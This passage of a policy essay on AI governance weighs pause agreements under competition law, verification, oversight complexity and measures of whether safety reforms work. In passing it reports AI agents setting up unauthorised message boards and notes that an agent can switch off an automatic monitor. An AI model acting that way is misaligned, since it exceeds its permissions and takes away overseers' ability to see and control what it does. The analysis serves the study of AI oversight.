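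American competition law may forbid AI companies from agreeing by contract to pause development. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without considering its purpose. In 1978, the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition endangered the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards an AI pause, but a company that relied on this and lost could owe triple damages. The clauses that would make a pause work, such as duties to notify rivals and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed. Guidance from the competition authorities would reduce the risk, and a law requiring the pause would largely remove it.

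Verification is the other difficulty. Nobody will wait for a rival whose data centres they cannot inspect. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause led no developer to stop. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the way to check promises to wait in democratic countries, but China is unlikely to admit them. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called his plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that other countries are unlikely to cooperate with rules that rich democracies wrote without them. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's essay, doubts that research will slow at all, though he thinks companies could withhold what they develop.

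A pause has worked before. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain genetic engineering experiments, and researchers appear to have complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on precautions in 1975. But most of these researchers worked at universities and had much less to lose from a pause than a company with shareholders does.

### The order of reform

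Several of these reforms depend on others. Investigators need logs, insurers need the loss data that investigators could supply, and an agreement on pace requires both evaluators and a change in the law. Record-keeping rules and access for evaluators are therefore sensible places to start, although neither would change much alone.

Some reforms also conflict with each other. A company that expects to pay for every accident has a reason to discourage its staff from reporting near misses. Aviation partly avoids this problem because American courts cannot use the safety board's conclusions in suits for damages, so victims have to prove their cases with other evidence. An agency that investigates AI accidents would probably need a similar rule.

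### More speed and more paperwork

Companies can treat a safeguard as a reason to go faster, as OpenAI did when it presented Astra's better behaviour as a reason to delegate more work. Shaw thinks shipowners tend to trade away gains in protection for better performance, and this may be one reason tankers stopped improving. Limits on pace and physical barriers, such as a double hull or a training network with no internet connection, are harder to exploit in this way. Regulators could also tie wider use to results, for instance by letting a company extend its agents' permissions only after serious incidents per hour fall.

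Perrow's theory suggests another objection, that added oversight makes a system more complex and so may cause accidents. Shaw describes something like this at sea, where crews had to satisfy the owner, the charterer, the flag state, the port and the terminal, each with its own forms. Senior officers did most of the paperwork, which left them less time to train their juniors or inspect the ship, and overworked crews began to tick boxes. AI developers may be heading the same way. Mowshowitz says Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy California and keeps another that it actually uses.

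The objection is stronger against some reforms than others. An automatic monitor adds a part that can fail or that an agent can switch off. An investigator who arrives after an accident adds no complexity to the system that failed, and an evaluator who can read the logs but not change them adds very little. Regulators could cut the paperwork by accepting one report for several purposes. Perrow wanted more outside organisations around dangerous industries, despite his warnings about complexity.

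### Signs that a reform has worked

The clearest sign of a change would be that the same failure stopped recurring while use of AI grew. OpenAI's agents set up unauthorised message boards in May, June and July 2026. A company that had learned from the first case would have prevented the third. The rate of serious incidents per unsupervised hour should also fall. If agents caused 40 serious incidents in 10 million unsupervised hours one year, and 50 in 100 million hours three years later, the rate would have fallen from 4 per million hours to 0.5, although slightly more outsiders would have been harmed. Calculating this rate would require somebody to make developers publish their agents' unsupervised hours.

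If the reforms work, near-miss reports should rise at first as staff come to trust the reporting system, while serious incidents fall. If both fall together, people may have stopped reporting. Developers should also find more of their own incidents before the victims do, and tell the victims within days.

Evidence about power will be rarer. It might be a record showing that an evaluator or a junior employee delayed a release against executives' wishes, in a month when a rival was launching a better model, and kept their job.
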